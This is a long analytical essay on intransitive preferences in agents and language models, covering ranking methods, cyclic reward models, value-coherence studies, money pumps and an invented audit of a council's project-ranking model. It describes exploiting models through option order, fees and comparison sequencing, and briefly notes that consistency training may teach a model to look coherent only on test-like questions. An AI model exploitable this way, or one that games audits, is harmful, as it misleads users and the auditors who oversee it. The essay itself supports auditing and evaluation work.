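The second algorithm, called stepwise, looks for minimum feedback arc sets, which are the smallest sets of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. For each set, it lists every ranking that agrees with the arrows left after that set is removed.

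niplav proves that the two algorithms always return the same rankings. Every complete ranking of n options has the same number of arrows, T. If the original graph has E arrows and someone removes r of them, they must then add T − (E − r) to complete the ranking, which makes 2r + T − E edits in total. Since T and E are fixed, the closest rankings are the ones that require the fewest removals.

Removing any one of the arrows between the three tasks breaks the cycle, so the algorithms return three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. niplav suggests applying a voting rule to multiple outputs, with each output as a voter, or borrowing methods for acting under moral uncertainty. Neither helps much here. Each task comes first, second and third exactly once, so a vote that awards points for position ends in a three-way tie.

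Larger graphs can have far more outputs. If a graph has no arrows, every ranking is equally close, so n options produce n! outputs. niplav counted the outputs for every graph with up to five options and for samples of larger ones:

| Options | Average number of closest rankings | Graphs with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 7 (sample) | 36.4 | 4% |

niplav conjectures that the average grows without limit. The table exaggerates the problem for forced-choice data, however, because many of these graphs have missing arrows or arrows in both directions. With exactly one arrow per pair, only two of the eight possible graphs of three options are cycles, so the average is 1.5.

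Finding even one closest ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the number of options. niplav proves NP-hardness by showing that a fast algorithm would also solve Slater's problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. Slater's problem asks for the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows in a graph with one arrow between each pair of options.

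The search is often easier than this suggests. Another of niplav's theorems shows that if every option in one group beats every option in another, the same is true in every output of minimal editing. An analyst whose 50 options divide this way into several small groups can therefore resolve each group separately.

### HodgeRank

The general form of the second method is HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed as a way to avoid such searches. It chooses scores s that minimise

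Σ w(i, j) · (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))².

Y(i, j) is the strength of the preference for i over j, and w(i, j) is the weight of that comparison, such as the number of trials. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the time needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of options.

HodgeRank still works when some pairs are missing, and it can then split the cyclic part into a curl and a harmonic part. The curl comes from cycles among three options whose pairs all have data. The harmonic part comes from longer loops that don't break down into such triples. For example, if an analyst arranges four options in a circle and compares only neighbours, and each option beats the next by the same margin, the whole cycle is harmonic.

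A large curl with a small harmonic part suggests that the broad order is reliable, but not the order of closely ranked options. Jiang and colleagues imagine food critics who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that a ranking should come with a certificate of reliability, based on how much of the data the scores fail to explain. If that share is large, they say, no reasonable ranking exists. By that standard the developer shouldn't trust the ranking of the three tasks, since 86% of the squared strength is cyclic. HodgeRank will still return scores, and someone who looks only at those won't see how poorly they fit the data. Jiang and colleagues add that cycles need not be noise.

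HodgeRank can also overturn preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 55% of the time, A over C 70% and B over C 95%. The majority preferences give the order A, B, C. But B's large margin over C raises its average log-odds to 0.91, compared with 0.35 for A, so HodgeRank puts B first. Minimal editing would leave the order unchanged.

niplav avoids this reversal with HodgeResolve, which runs HodgeRank with every arrow set to the same strength. It leaves a consistent ranking unchanged and runs in polynomial time. The three tasks all score zero, though, so the result is a three-way tie. Allowing ties guarantees a single output, but in this case it leaves the developer with no guidance.

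### Consistent subsets that a ranking destroys

An agent may rank fruits consistently and dairy products consistently even though its preferences over all foods form cycles. Ideally, a method for resolving the cycles would preserve these consistent rankings. niplav's criterion is that each consistent subset that can't be enlarged without becoming inconsistent should be preserved in at least one of the method's outputs.

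Neither method meets the criterion. In samples of graphs with seven options, minimal editing preserved such a subset in an average of 93% of its outputs, compared with 83% for HodgeResolve. This comparison overstates HodgeResolve's performance, because a tie counts as preserving a preference in either direction.

niplav also proves that no method can meet the criterion with a number of outputs that grows only polynomially. The proof stacks k three-option cycles on top of one another, so that every option in a higher cycle beats every option in the lower ones. A consistent subset that can't be enlarged contains two options from each cycle, and there are three ways to choose them, so there are 3ᵏ such subsets. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2ᵏ subsets. The method therefore needs at least 1.5ᵏ rankings. That is 58 for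 ten cycles and more than 600 million for fifty. It follows that no polynomial-time method can meet the criterion either, because listing the rankings alone would take too long.

The theorem applies to lists of rankings. The original graph contains the same information much more compactly, since fifty cycles need only 150 options and the arrows between them. A developer who needs a ranking should therefore keep the graph as well.

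### Acting only on what is not in dispute

Suppose the developer adds a fourth task, D, which the model chooses over each of the others in only 0.7% of trials (a log-odds of −5). The developer can rule out D without deciding what to do about the cycle. Two methods from economics generalise this idea.

*Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) defines an unambiguous choice relation. Roughly, x is unambiguously chosen over y if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this relation contains no cycles, and no other criterion ranks more options without overruling some of the agent's choices.

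Language models' answers are partly random, so the developer has to decide how rare a choice must be to count as "never". With a limit of 1%, A, B and C are each unambiguously chosen over D. None of the three is unambiguously chosen over another, because even in the most one-sided pair, A and B, the model picks B about 5% of the time.

At a temperature of zero, the relation would reproduce the cycle. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, points out that the relation may not be transitive if the data contain only pairwise choices. The developer therefore also needs to ask the model to choose from A, B and C together. If it picks A, it has chosen A with C available, so C is no longer unambiguously chosen over A. The relation still ranks A over B and B over C, but it no longer contains a cycle. If the order or wording changes the model's pick, so that it sometimes picks each task, the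 relation ranks none of the three above another.

Nishimura's own method, the transitive core, needs only pairwise choices. It ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

- If the agent finds z at least as good as x, it also finds z at least as good as y.
- If the agent finds y at least as good as z, it also finds x at least as good as z.

The core doesn't rank A above B, because the model prefers C to A but not to B. It omits the other two preferences in the cycle for the same reason. It does rank A above D, because the only task the model prefers to A is C, which it also prefers to D, and it doesn't prefer D to any other task. The same reasoning puts B and C above D. The core therefore rules out D but doesn't rank A, B and C against each other.

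Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. One of them, neutrality, requires that renaming the options doesn't affect the result. Without the log-odds, the options in a three-way cycle are interchangeable, so neutrality gives no basis for dropping C over A rather than A over B. Another axiom, prudence, forbids ranking x above y if the agent only ever chooses y. A third requires the rule to keep any preference that isn't part of a cycle, such as A over D.

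A cautious method can leave many pairs unranked because of one inconsistent preference. Suppose an agent ranks ten options consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best. Minimal editing would reverse that one preference and recover the full ranking. The transitive core ranks the middle eight options but leaves the best and the worst unranked against every other option, so it ranks only 28 of the 45 pairs.

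The core can also rank options that the agent's direct answers leave tied. Suppose three options have values of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent notices only differences larger than 1.5. It is indifferent between neighbouring options but prefers the third to the first. The core ranks the second above the first because the agent prefers the third option to the first but not to the second. It also ranks the third above the second, since only the third is preferred to the first, and this recovers the whole order.

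Another of Nishimura's results applies to groups whose members have the same values but different beliefs about what will happen. If the group counts one option as at least as good as another whenever any member thinks so, its preferences may not be transitive. The transitive core then keeps only the comparisons on which all members agree. This suggests the core may also suit an agent with several competing outlooks, although the theorem doesn't cover every mixture of rankings.

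The uniqueness result requires an answer for every pair. If the data may be incomplete, no rule satisfies all six axioms, so the method doesn't suit studies that ask only about the most informative pairs. Nishimura also assumes that the agent has a complete, transitive preference relation underneath its mistakes, but someone who doubts this can still use the core to rule out D.

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, suggest describing an agent with two relations instead of one. The first contains only the comparisons the agent finds easy. It is transitive but may be incomplete. The second records what the agent chooses from each pair. It is complete but may be cyclic. For the four tasks, the first could rank A, B and C above D, while the second would also contain the cycle among A, B and C. The developer can use the first to rule out options and the second to predict choices.

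Inconsistent preferences over gambles are harder to resolve. niplav found no satisfactory method for arbitrary cases, partly because a graph of the prizes can't record every preference between mixtures of them. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) offers a cautious alternative, which is to look for the largest transitive part of an agent's preferences that also satisfies the independence axiom and fits coherently with the rest.

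### Preference models that keep cycles

Developers who train language models on human judgements face a similar choice on a larger scale. A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it can't represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* discusses two models that can.

The General Preference Model represents each response by a list of numbers, called a vector. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of preferring x to y can be written, up to a scale factor, as

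x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

This expression changes sign when x and y are swapped, as log-odds should. It reproduces the three-task example exactly with A at (1, 0), B at (−2, 3) and C at (0, −1). It gives 1 × 3 − 0 × (−2) = 3 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for C over A.

A model that gives each response only two numbers can't represent an option D that beats all of A, B and C, or one that loses to all three. If we draw the vectors as arrows from a central point, each option beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The arrows for A, B and C surround the centre, so no fourth arrow can beat or lose to all three. The paper proves that a model needs at least four numbers per response to represent an option that beats every member of a cycle, and that for any fixed number, some cycles are too complex for the model to represent such an option.

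The paper's own Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score, r, for each response:

log-odds of x over y = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part.

This is the same kind of split as in Hodge decomposition. In the example, scores of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 give the consistent part, and three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, give a cyclic part of 2 for each comparison. D loses to all three other options if its score is low enough.

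The hybrid improved on both a Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and did especially well on ties. With the small model Gemma-2B-it, for example, the improvement was 1.23%. The results support the more flexible formula, but they are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic, because better handling of ties doesn't require cycles.

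A model that represents a cycle doesn't determine which response to give. The paper's training method uses the game described earlier, with choice rates as payoffs, and searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. It starts with the consistent part of the preferences and gradually adds the cyclic part. If the three tasks were responses, a language model that reached this solution would give C most often, about 43% of the time.

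### Removing cycles as noise

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, take the opposite approach. Their method, PGED, has several language models judge the same responses and builds a preference graph from each model's verdicts. It then combines the graphs and removes the remaining cycles, treating them as noise. They report that a group of small judges, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, outperformed the much larger Qwen2 72B. They tested the method on ten benchmarks, for ranking models, selecting responses and choosing training data.

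Treating cycles as noise makes sense when the judges are all trying to estimate the same thing, such as which answer is correct. The method's theoretical guarantees are about recovering a true preference structure, so they give no reason to remove a cycle when no consistent structure exists. Combining judges would also be a poor way to learn which task a particular model prefers, because the other judges' verdicts are not evidence of its values. Even when used as intended, the method could mistake a real disagreement between consistent judges for noise.

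### How to act

The developer should first see what the cautious methods can settle. Even without knowing where the cycle came from, the developer can choose an option that beats every member of it, if there is one, and rule out any option that loses to every member, as D does.

What to do about the remaining options depends on the likely source of the cycle and whether the developer can ask again:

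| Likely source | If the developer can ask again | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Order, labels or wording | Balance the conditions and use the averaged log-odds | Use only preferences that held in every condition |
| Chance answers to near ties | Stop once another round would cost more than it could gain | Pick any of the nearly tied options |
| Descriptions that are too coarse | Describe the options as they will actually be | Use the answers that best fit the actual situation |
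| False beliefs | Correct the facts first | Apply the agent's aims to the correct facts |
| Mixture of rankings | Look for an option that every ranking finds acceptable | Take turns if the decision recurs |
| Values that depend on the comparison | Ask for a choice from the full set | Overrule the weakest preference |

In the last case, asking the model to choose from the full set is often better than trying to resolve its pairwise preferences. The developer wants to know which task to assign when all three are available, and pairwise questions don't test this. The three-way question needs the same care as the pairwise ones, including presenting the tasks in all six orders. If the model reliably picks B, the developer has a good reason to assign B, even though the model prefers A when offered only those two.

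Another round of questions is worthwhile if the chance that it will change the decision, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds its cost. If there is a 20% chance that new answers would prevent a $500 mistake, the developer should be willing to spend up to $100 on them. Questions to a language model usually cost little, so by this rule asking again is worthwhile for all but minor decisions. The rule matters more when the agent is a person who will lose patience, or when asking would delay something urgent.

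If the decision is minor and easy to reverse, the developer can assign A and let the model switch later. The developer needs to limit the number of switches, since each one uses resources and the cycle has no end. Trying the tasks also provides new evidence, since the model may no longer choose to switch once it has done one of them.

An irreversible decision calls for more caution. Suppose the developer plans to train the model for one task in a way that will leave it unable to do the others. It would be better to postpone the training, or to choose a version that keeps the other tasks possible, even if it is slightly worse at the chosen task. If the developer can't wait and can't ask again, A is the most defensible choice. It overrules only the preference for C over A, while choosing C would overrule a preference of 88% and choosing B one of 95%. This assumes that the preferences the model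 expresses most reliably matter most to it. If one of the tasks might cause the model serious harm, the developer should give that risk more weight than any difference in log-odds.

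## Auditing a learned agent that shows cycles

A developer who wants to give a model the task it prefers has good reason to remove the effects of order and wording. An auditor, however, wants to know what the model will do in use and whether anyone could exploit it, so an elicitation artefact matters to the audit whenever the conditions that produce it recur.

Suppose a shopping site always lists the sponsored product first, and its assistant favours whatever it reads first. Averaging its choices over both orders would show which product the assistant prefers, but would poorly predict what it buys.

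People can also exploit an artefact. The agent in the earlier example ranks its options A, B, C but favours whichever it reads first. A trader who always names the new option first can get the agent to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, each more often than not. If the trader repeats every refused offer and charges a fee too small to affect the agent's choices, the agent will keep paying to go around a cycle that its ranking doesn't contain.

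Wording can have a similar effect. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered related forecasting questions in separate chats. The model gave a 3% chance that a conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". This inconsistency is in beliefs rather than preferences, but someone could still profit from it if the model traded at these probabilities. They could buy a bet that pays $100 from the model for $3 under the first wording and sell it back for $10 under the second.

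An auditor should report two cycle rates, one measured under the conditions in which people will use the model and one measured after controlling for artefacts. The first helps to predict the model's behaviour. The gap between them shows how much of the cycling a developer could remove without retraining, for example by shuffling the options.

### *Utility Engineering* and its critics

Mazeika and colleagues ran their forced-choice questions on 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. The share of random triples that formed a cycle fell steeply, to under 1%, as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models also chose more decisively. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

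A rate that low rules out guessing, but it is weaker evidence that the models' values became more consistent. A model with a fixed ranking will show fewer cycles as it makes fewer random errors. Random triples are also an easy test if most contain outcomes that differ greatly in value. Xu's language-model judge, for example, violated transitivity about twice as often when the responses it compared were close in quality.

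In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a harder test from the same outcomes. They used a language model to write weaker and stronger versions of each outcome, forming a "ladder" of seven from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model had checked them. They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, asking each question ten times in each order. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same statement.

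The main measure is strict monotonicity. A ladder passes against a given statement if its win rate never falls from one version to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% passed. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they identified the improvement with an average accuracy of 97.3%, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the failures.

Larger models didn't reliably do better, and reasoning before answering helped most of the models that the study tested both ways:

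| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. But strict monotonicity is a demanding test, because one dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the win rate fell at only about one step in twelve. Many dips also don't create cycles. If a model chooses one version over a statement 90% of the time and an improved version 80% of the time, it fails the test but still prefers both versions to the statement. A cycle appears only when the win rate falls from above 50% to below it.

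A model that ignores the improvements can also score well, because its win rate stays flat and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates barely rose from the worst version to the best. The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%. The study calculated its choice rates from the model's word probabilities, and such rates almost never tie exactly, so a tiny dip is enough to fail. An auditor who uses ladders should report the size of each dip and whether it crosses 50%.

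The two studies can both be right, because larger models may produce fewer cycles among outcomes that differ greatly while still choosing inconsistently between similar ones. An auditor should test both kinds of choice and give more weight to whichever is closer to what the model will face in use.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenge a different result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, presenting every pair in both directions. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, much as the original study found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer every time.

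Khan and colleagues argue that answers like these come largely from the question format. Order effects can't be the whole explanation, because Khan's team, like Mazeika's, presented the options in both orders, and the four-point scale still produced a ranking. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that shows only when it must choose, or it may have learned in training to answer neutrally whenever it can.

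For an auditor, the relevant format is the one that matches the model's job. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about the value of life, a system that assigns the last ambulance can't decline to choose. The experiment doesn't test Mazeika's cycle rates. If anything, it shows how easily a format can lower such a rate, since a model that answers "No preference" to everything has no cycles.

### Comparing answers with behaviour

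These studies all measure answers to questions. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compare what models say they like with what they do in a simple virtual environment. They first used three open-ended prompts, 100 times each, to ask several of Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, then picked out the most common topics.

They then placed each model in a virtual hallway with four rooms. Each room held 20 letters on one theme: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could move between them and read letters as it liked. The experimenters changed which theme was in which room between sessions, so that a habit of entering Room 1 wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for a theme. In some sessions they added costs and rewards to see whether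 they changed the model's choices.

Overall, stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. A second experiment gave the models a questionnaire about purpose, autonomy and other aspects of wellbeing. Their answers generally changed when the prompt changed in ways that preserved its meaning.

The agreement between words and actions is encouraging, but the four themes differ so much that a model could rank favourite topics above insults under almost any test. The model wrote a short description of each room during the tour and saw those descriptions before every later decision, so its words may have influenced its actions. Zhou and Ackerman found no such agreement when they tested whether models write better for causes they prefer. Choosing what to read and working harder for a cause are different behaviours, and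 an auditor should test the one that matters for the model's job.

Tagliabue and Dung designed the experiment to study AI welfare, but an auditor could adapt it to look for cycles. Locking two of the four rooms at a time would give six pairwise choices, and so four triples to check. Adding a penalty for entering the preferred room would show how strong each preference is. If a cycle appears in both the model's answers and its movements, it is less likely to come from a particular prompt.

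### Testing the axioms and building money pumps

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tests models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. It tests transitivity by asking about all three pairs in a triple and counting the triples with consistent answers. In several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Prompting a model to act out an emotion, or inducing one by altering its internal activity, made its choices slightly less consistent.

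These scores partly measure skills other than having consistent preferences. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a good score shows that the model can follow that instruction and compare the gambles. The transitivity questions usually leave the goal open, which makes them better evidence about the model's own preferences. But one of the published triples includes a choice between telling a lie that saves a life and telling the truth and letting someone die. The lie is the only one of the three options in which nobody dies, so most models will prefer it to both others, which makes a cycle impossible.

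The instructions may also have added noise. One prompt includes the instruction "You must choose one option" but lists "Indifferent" as an allowed answer. In a published transcript, a model choosing between $20 and $30 writes in its reasoning that it can't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", then picks the $30. An auditor would record indifference from the reasoning but a preference from the answer.

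Another result shows why auditors should look at individual answers. Tak and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B Instruct, when choosing between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, mostly followed the order of the options. Because that order was randomised, the effect cancelled out across answers and the model seemed to have no preference.

An auditor can test exploitability more directly by trying to exploit the model. Andrews reports that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper did this in 2025 by building money pumps from language models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. Someone who sold the model a bet paying $100 on each outcome,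 priced at those probabilities, would collect $105 and pay out $100.

Chadwick and her colleagues also reduced the inconsistencies by correcting the models' outputs afterwards. A correction like this can protect users without changing the model, so an auditor should test both the finished product and the uncorrected model.

A money pump worked out on paper overstates the risk if the model would refuse some of the trades. The auditor should offer the trades in a single conversation, each for a fee, and record whether the model detects the cycle. The auditor should also try separate conversations, because a model that has no record of its earlier trades can't detect the cycle.

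*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that exploitability is unavoidable because any system that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions. Even if that is right, an auditor still has to measure how often a particular model makes exploitable choices and how large the resulting losses could be.

### How training against inconsistency changes the evidence

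Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning with Logic*, test whether a model's judgements are transitive, stay the same when the options swap places, and reverse when the question asks which option is worse. Their technique, REPAIR, refines and expands the training data to make judgements more consistent, and they report that it keeps the model aligned with human preferences.

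In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead remove inconsistent judgements from the data used to train a language-model judge. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare pairs of responses from 14 language models to the same questions, with each pair shown in both orders. For each question, they drew a graph of the verdicts, found the groups of responses connected by cycles, and ranked the responses in each group by number of wins. They discarded every verdict that disagreed with this ranking, about 20% of the data, and trained a smaller model on the rest.

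The share of responses in inconsistent groups averaged 64.3% for judges trained on all the data and 50.5% for those trained on the filtered data. Removing a random 20% made little difference, so the improvement came from the choice of verdicts to remove. It also carried over to question sets the judges hadn't trained on. But their agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

These percentages are much higher than Mazeika's rate of less than 1%, but they measure something different. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best. Only 5 of the 35 triples form a cycle, but all seven responses belong to one inconsistent group, so ELSPR's measure would be 100%. ELSPR also treats a verdict that changes with the order of the responses as a tie, and such ties can connect responses into a group without a strict cycle. Auditors should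 therefore compare cycle rates from different studies only if the rates measure the same thing.

After training of this kind, a low cycle rate is weaker evidence about the model's values. The model may have settled on one ranking, or it may have learned to answer consistently only on questions that look like the training data, while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The filter also determines which preferences remain. In a large group of responses, it removes the verdict that disagrees with the win counts, and nobody has checked whether that verdict was wrong.

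An auditor should therefore ask the developer what consistency training the model received, and test a copy from before that training if one exists. The auditor should also withhold some tests from the developer. If a model was trained on pairwise questions, for example, the auditor can have it spend a budget or choose which of several requests to handle first. Cycles that disappear from the model's answers to pairwise questions but persist in these tasks suggest that the training changed little beyond those answers.

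Andrews proposes penalties that developers could use to measure inconsistency or train against it. The simplest applies to probabilities and equals the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked from betting against the model. For the two election forecasts of 50% and 55%, the best strategy is to put half the stake on each bet, which earns 0.5 × (0.50 + 0.55) − 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 cents per dollar.

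A second penalty applies to purchases. Suppose a model has $5 to spend on apples and loaves:

| Prices | What the model buys | Cost | Cost of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, loaves $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| Apples $2, loaves $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

Each time, the model buys one bundle when it could have bought the other for less, so its choices imply that it prefers each bundle to the other. The contradiction disappears if we treat the model as having only 80% of its budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A third penalty applies the same idea to investments and tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all the choices.

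Each penalty is zero whenever some objective could explain the behaviour. A model that scores zero therefore has no inconsistency of that type anywhere in the data tested. The penalty doesn't reveal what the objective is, so a model that spent its whole budget on poison at every price would also score zero.

Andrews states that coherence is not enough for good behaviour and that the penalties should complement other training signals. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that the proposal includes no training experiments.

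A low cycle rate is no evidence of good values, because reversing all of a model's preferences leaves the number of cycles unchanged. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing those preferences still produces a cycle. A model that ranks rescue above neglect and neglect above cruelty has as many cycles as one with the opposite ranking. *Utility Engineering* reports highly consistent models that value AI systems above some people.

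### An invented audit

In this invented example, a city council plans to use a language model to help choose between 12 projects, including a flood barrier, a bus route and a library. The model will compare projects two at a time. Twelve projects make 66 pairs and 220 triples. Khan and colleagues recommend registering an evaluation plan in advance, so the auditor first writes down the tests and the rules for counting a cycle.

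| Step | Cycles found | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about each pair once, as the council's software would | 40 | The count, the exact prompt and the number expected from guessing |
| Ask about each pair in both orders | 22 | Which answers changed, and how many triples still have three clear answers |
| Ask 50 times in each order | 9 | Choice rates for each order, and any new cycles |
| Add costs, numbers served and completion dates | 6 | The details added, and the result of adding irrelevant ones |
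| Test whether a mixture of rankings could explain the rest | 2 | The three choice rates for every cycle, including those that a mixture could explain |

Guessing would produce about 55 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.4. The first result, 40, is only a little better. It is also the best estimate of how inconsistent the software would be if the council asked each question once, so the auditor should keep it in the report even though most of these cycles later disappear.

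In the second step, eight pairs get different answers in the two orders, and the auditor records them as ties. Only 144 triples still have three clear answers, so part of the fall from 40 cycles to 22 comes from having fewer triples to count. The cycle rate falls less sharply, from 18% to 15%. The auditor can't yet attribute all eight changes to the order, because a second answer might have differed by chance.

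Repeating the questions shows that five of the eight pairs depend reliably on the order and that the other three were close to ties. Fifteen of the 22 cycles disappear and two new ones appear among triples that previously contained a tie, which leaves nine. The auditor should report both changes, because the net fall of 13 hides the two new cycles. The council could remove the order effect by having the software ask in both orders and combine the answers.

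Fuller descriptions remove three more cycles. Adding irrelevant details of the same length, such as the colour of the signs, leaves all nine in place, so missing information probably caused the three. The council should require applicants to supply it, because otherwise those cycles are likely to come back.

In the last step, the auditor collects 400 new answers for each pair in the six remaining cycles. A mixture's three choice rates can sum to at most 2, but the auditor rules out a mixture only if the sum is at least 2.10, to allow for chance and for testing six cycles. Two cycles meet this threshold, with sums of 2.58 and 2.31. The auditor should list the other four as unresolved, because a lower sum doesn't prove that a mixture produced them. The whole audit takes about 27,000 short answers, compared with roughly 420,000 for each model that Ajayi and colleagues tested.

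The stronger of the two remaining cycles has these rates:

- The flood barrier beats the library 92% of the time.
- The library beats the bus route 88% of the time.
- The bus route beats the flood barrier 78% of the time.

This cycle lets whoever arranges the comparisons influence the result. Suppose an official has the model compare two of the projects and then compares the winner with the third. If the choices are independent, the project that waits for the second round usually wins:

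| First comparison | Project that waits | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Library and bus route | Flood barrier | 84% |
| Flood barrier and library | Bus route | 73% |
| Bus route and flood barrier | Library | 70% |

No money changes hands and each answer looks reasonable on its own, so the council might never notice. It should stop using sequences of pairwise comparisons for these projects. The software can instead show the model all three at once, in every order, or pass the decision to a person.

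The auditor then looks for the source of the two cycles. Asking the model factual questions about each project may reveal a mistake in its answers, such as that the bus route already exists. If correcting the mistake removes the cycle, the developer can add the fact to the prompt. If not, the auditor can check whether the model's stated reasons predict its choices between new projects. If they do, the auditor should report the cycle as a possible value.

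The developer shouldn't train the cycle away until someone has decided which of the three judgements is wrong. Training could produce any of three rankings, each putting a different project first, and a later audit would find no cycle in any of them. If the council decides that flood protection should come first, the developer can train towards that decision openly and the auditor can test for it.

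The auditor also has to examine the preferences that don't form cycles. If the model consistently favoured projects in wealthy districts, it could pass every step of this audit without showing a cycle. To check for this, the auditor can swap the districts' names while keeping the projects the same and see whether the ranking changes.
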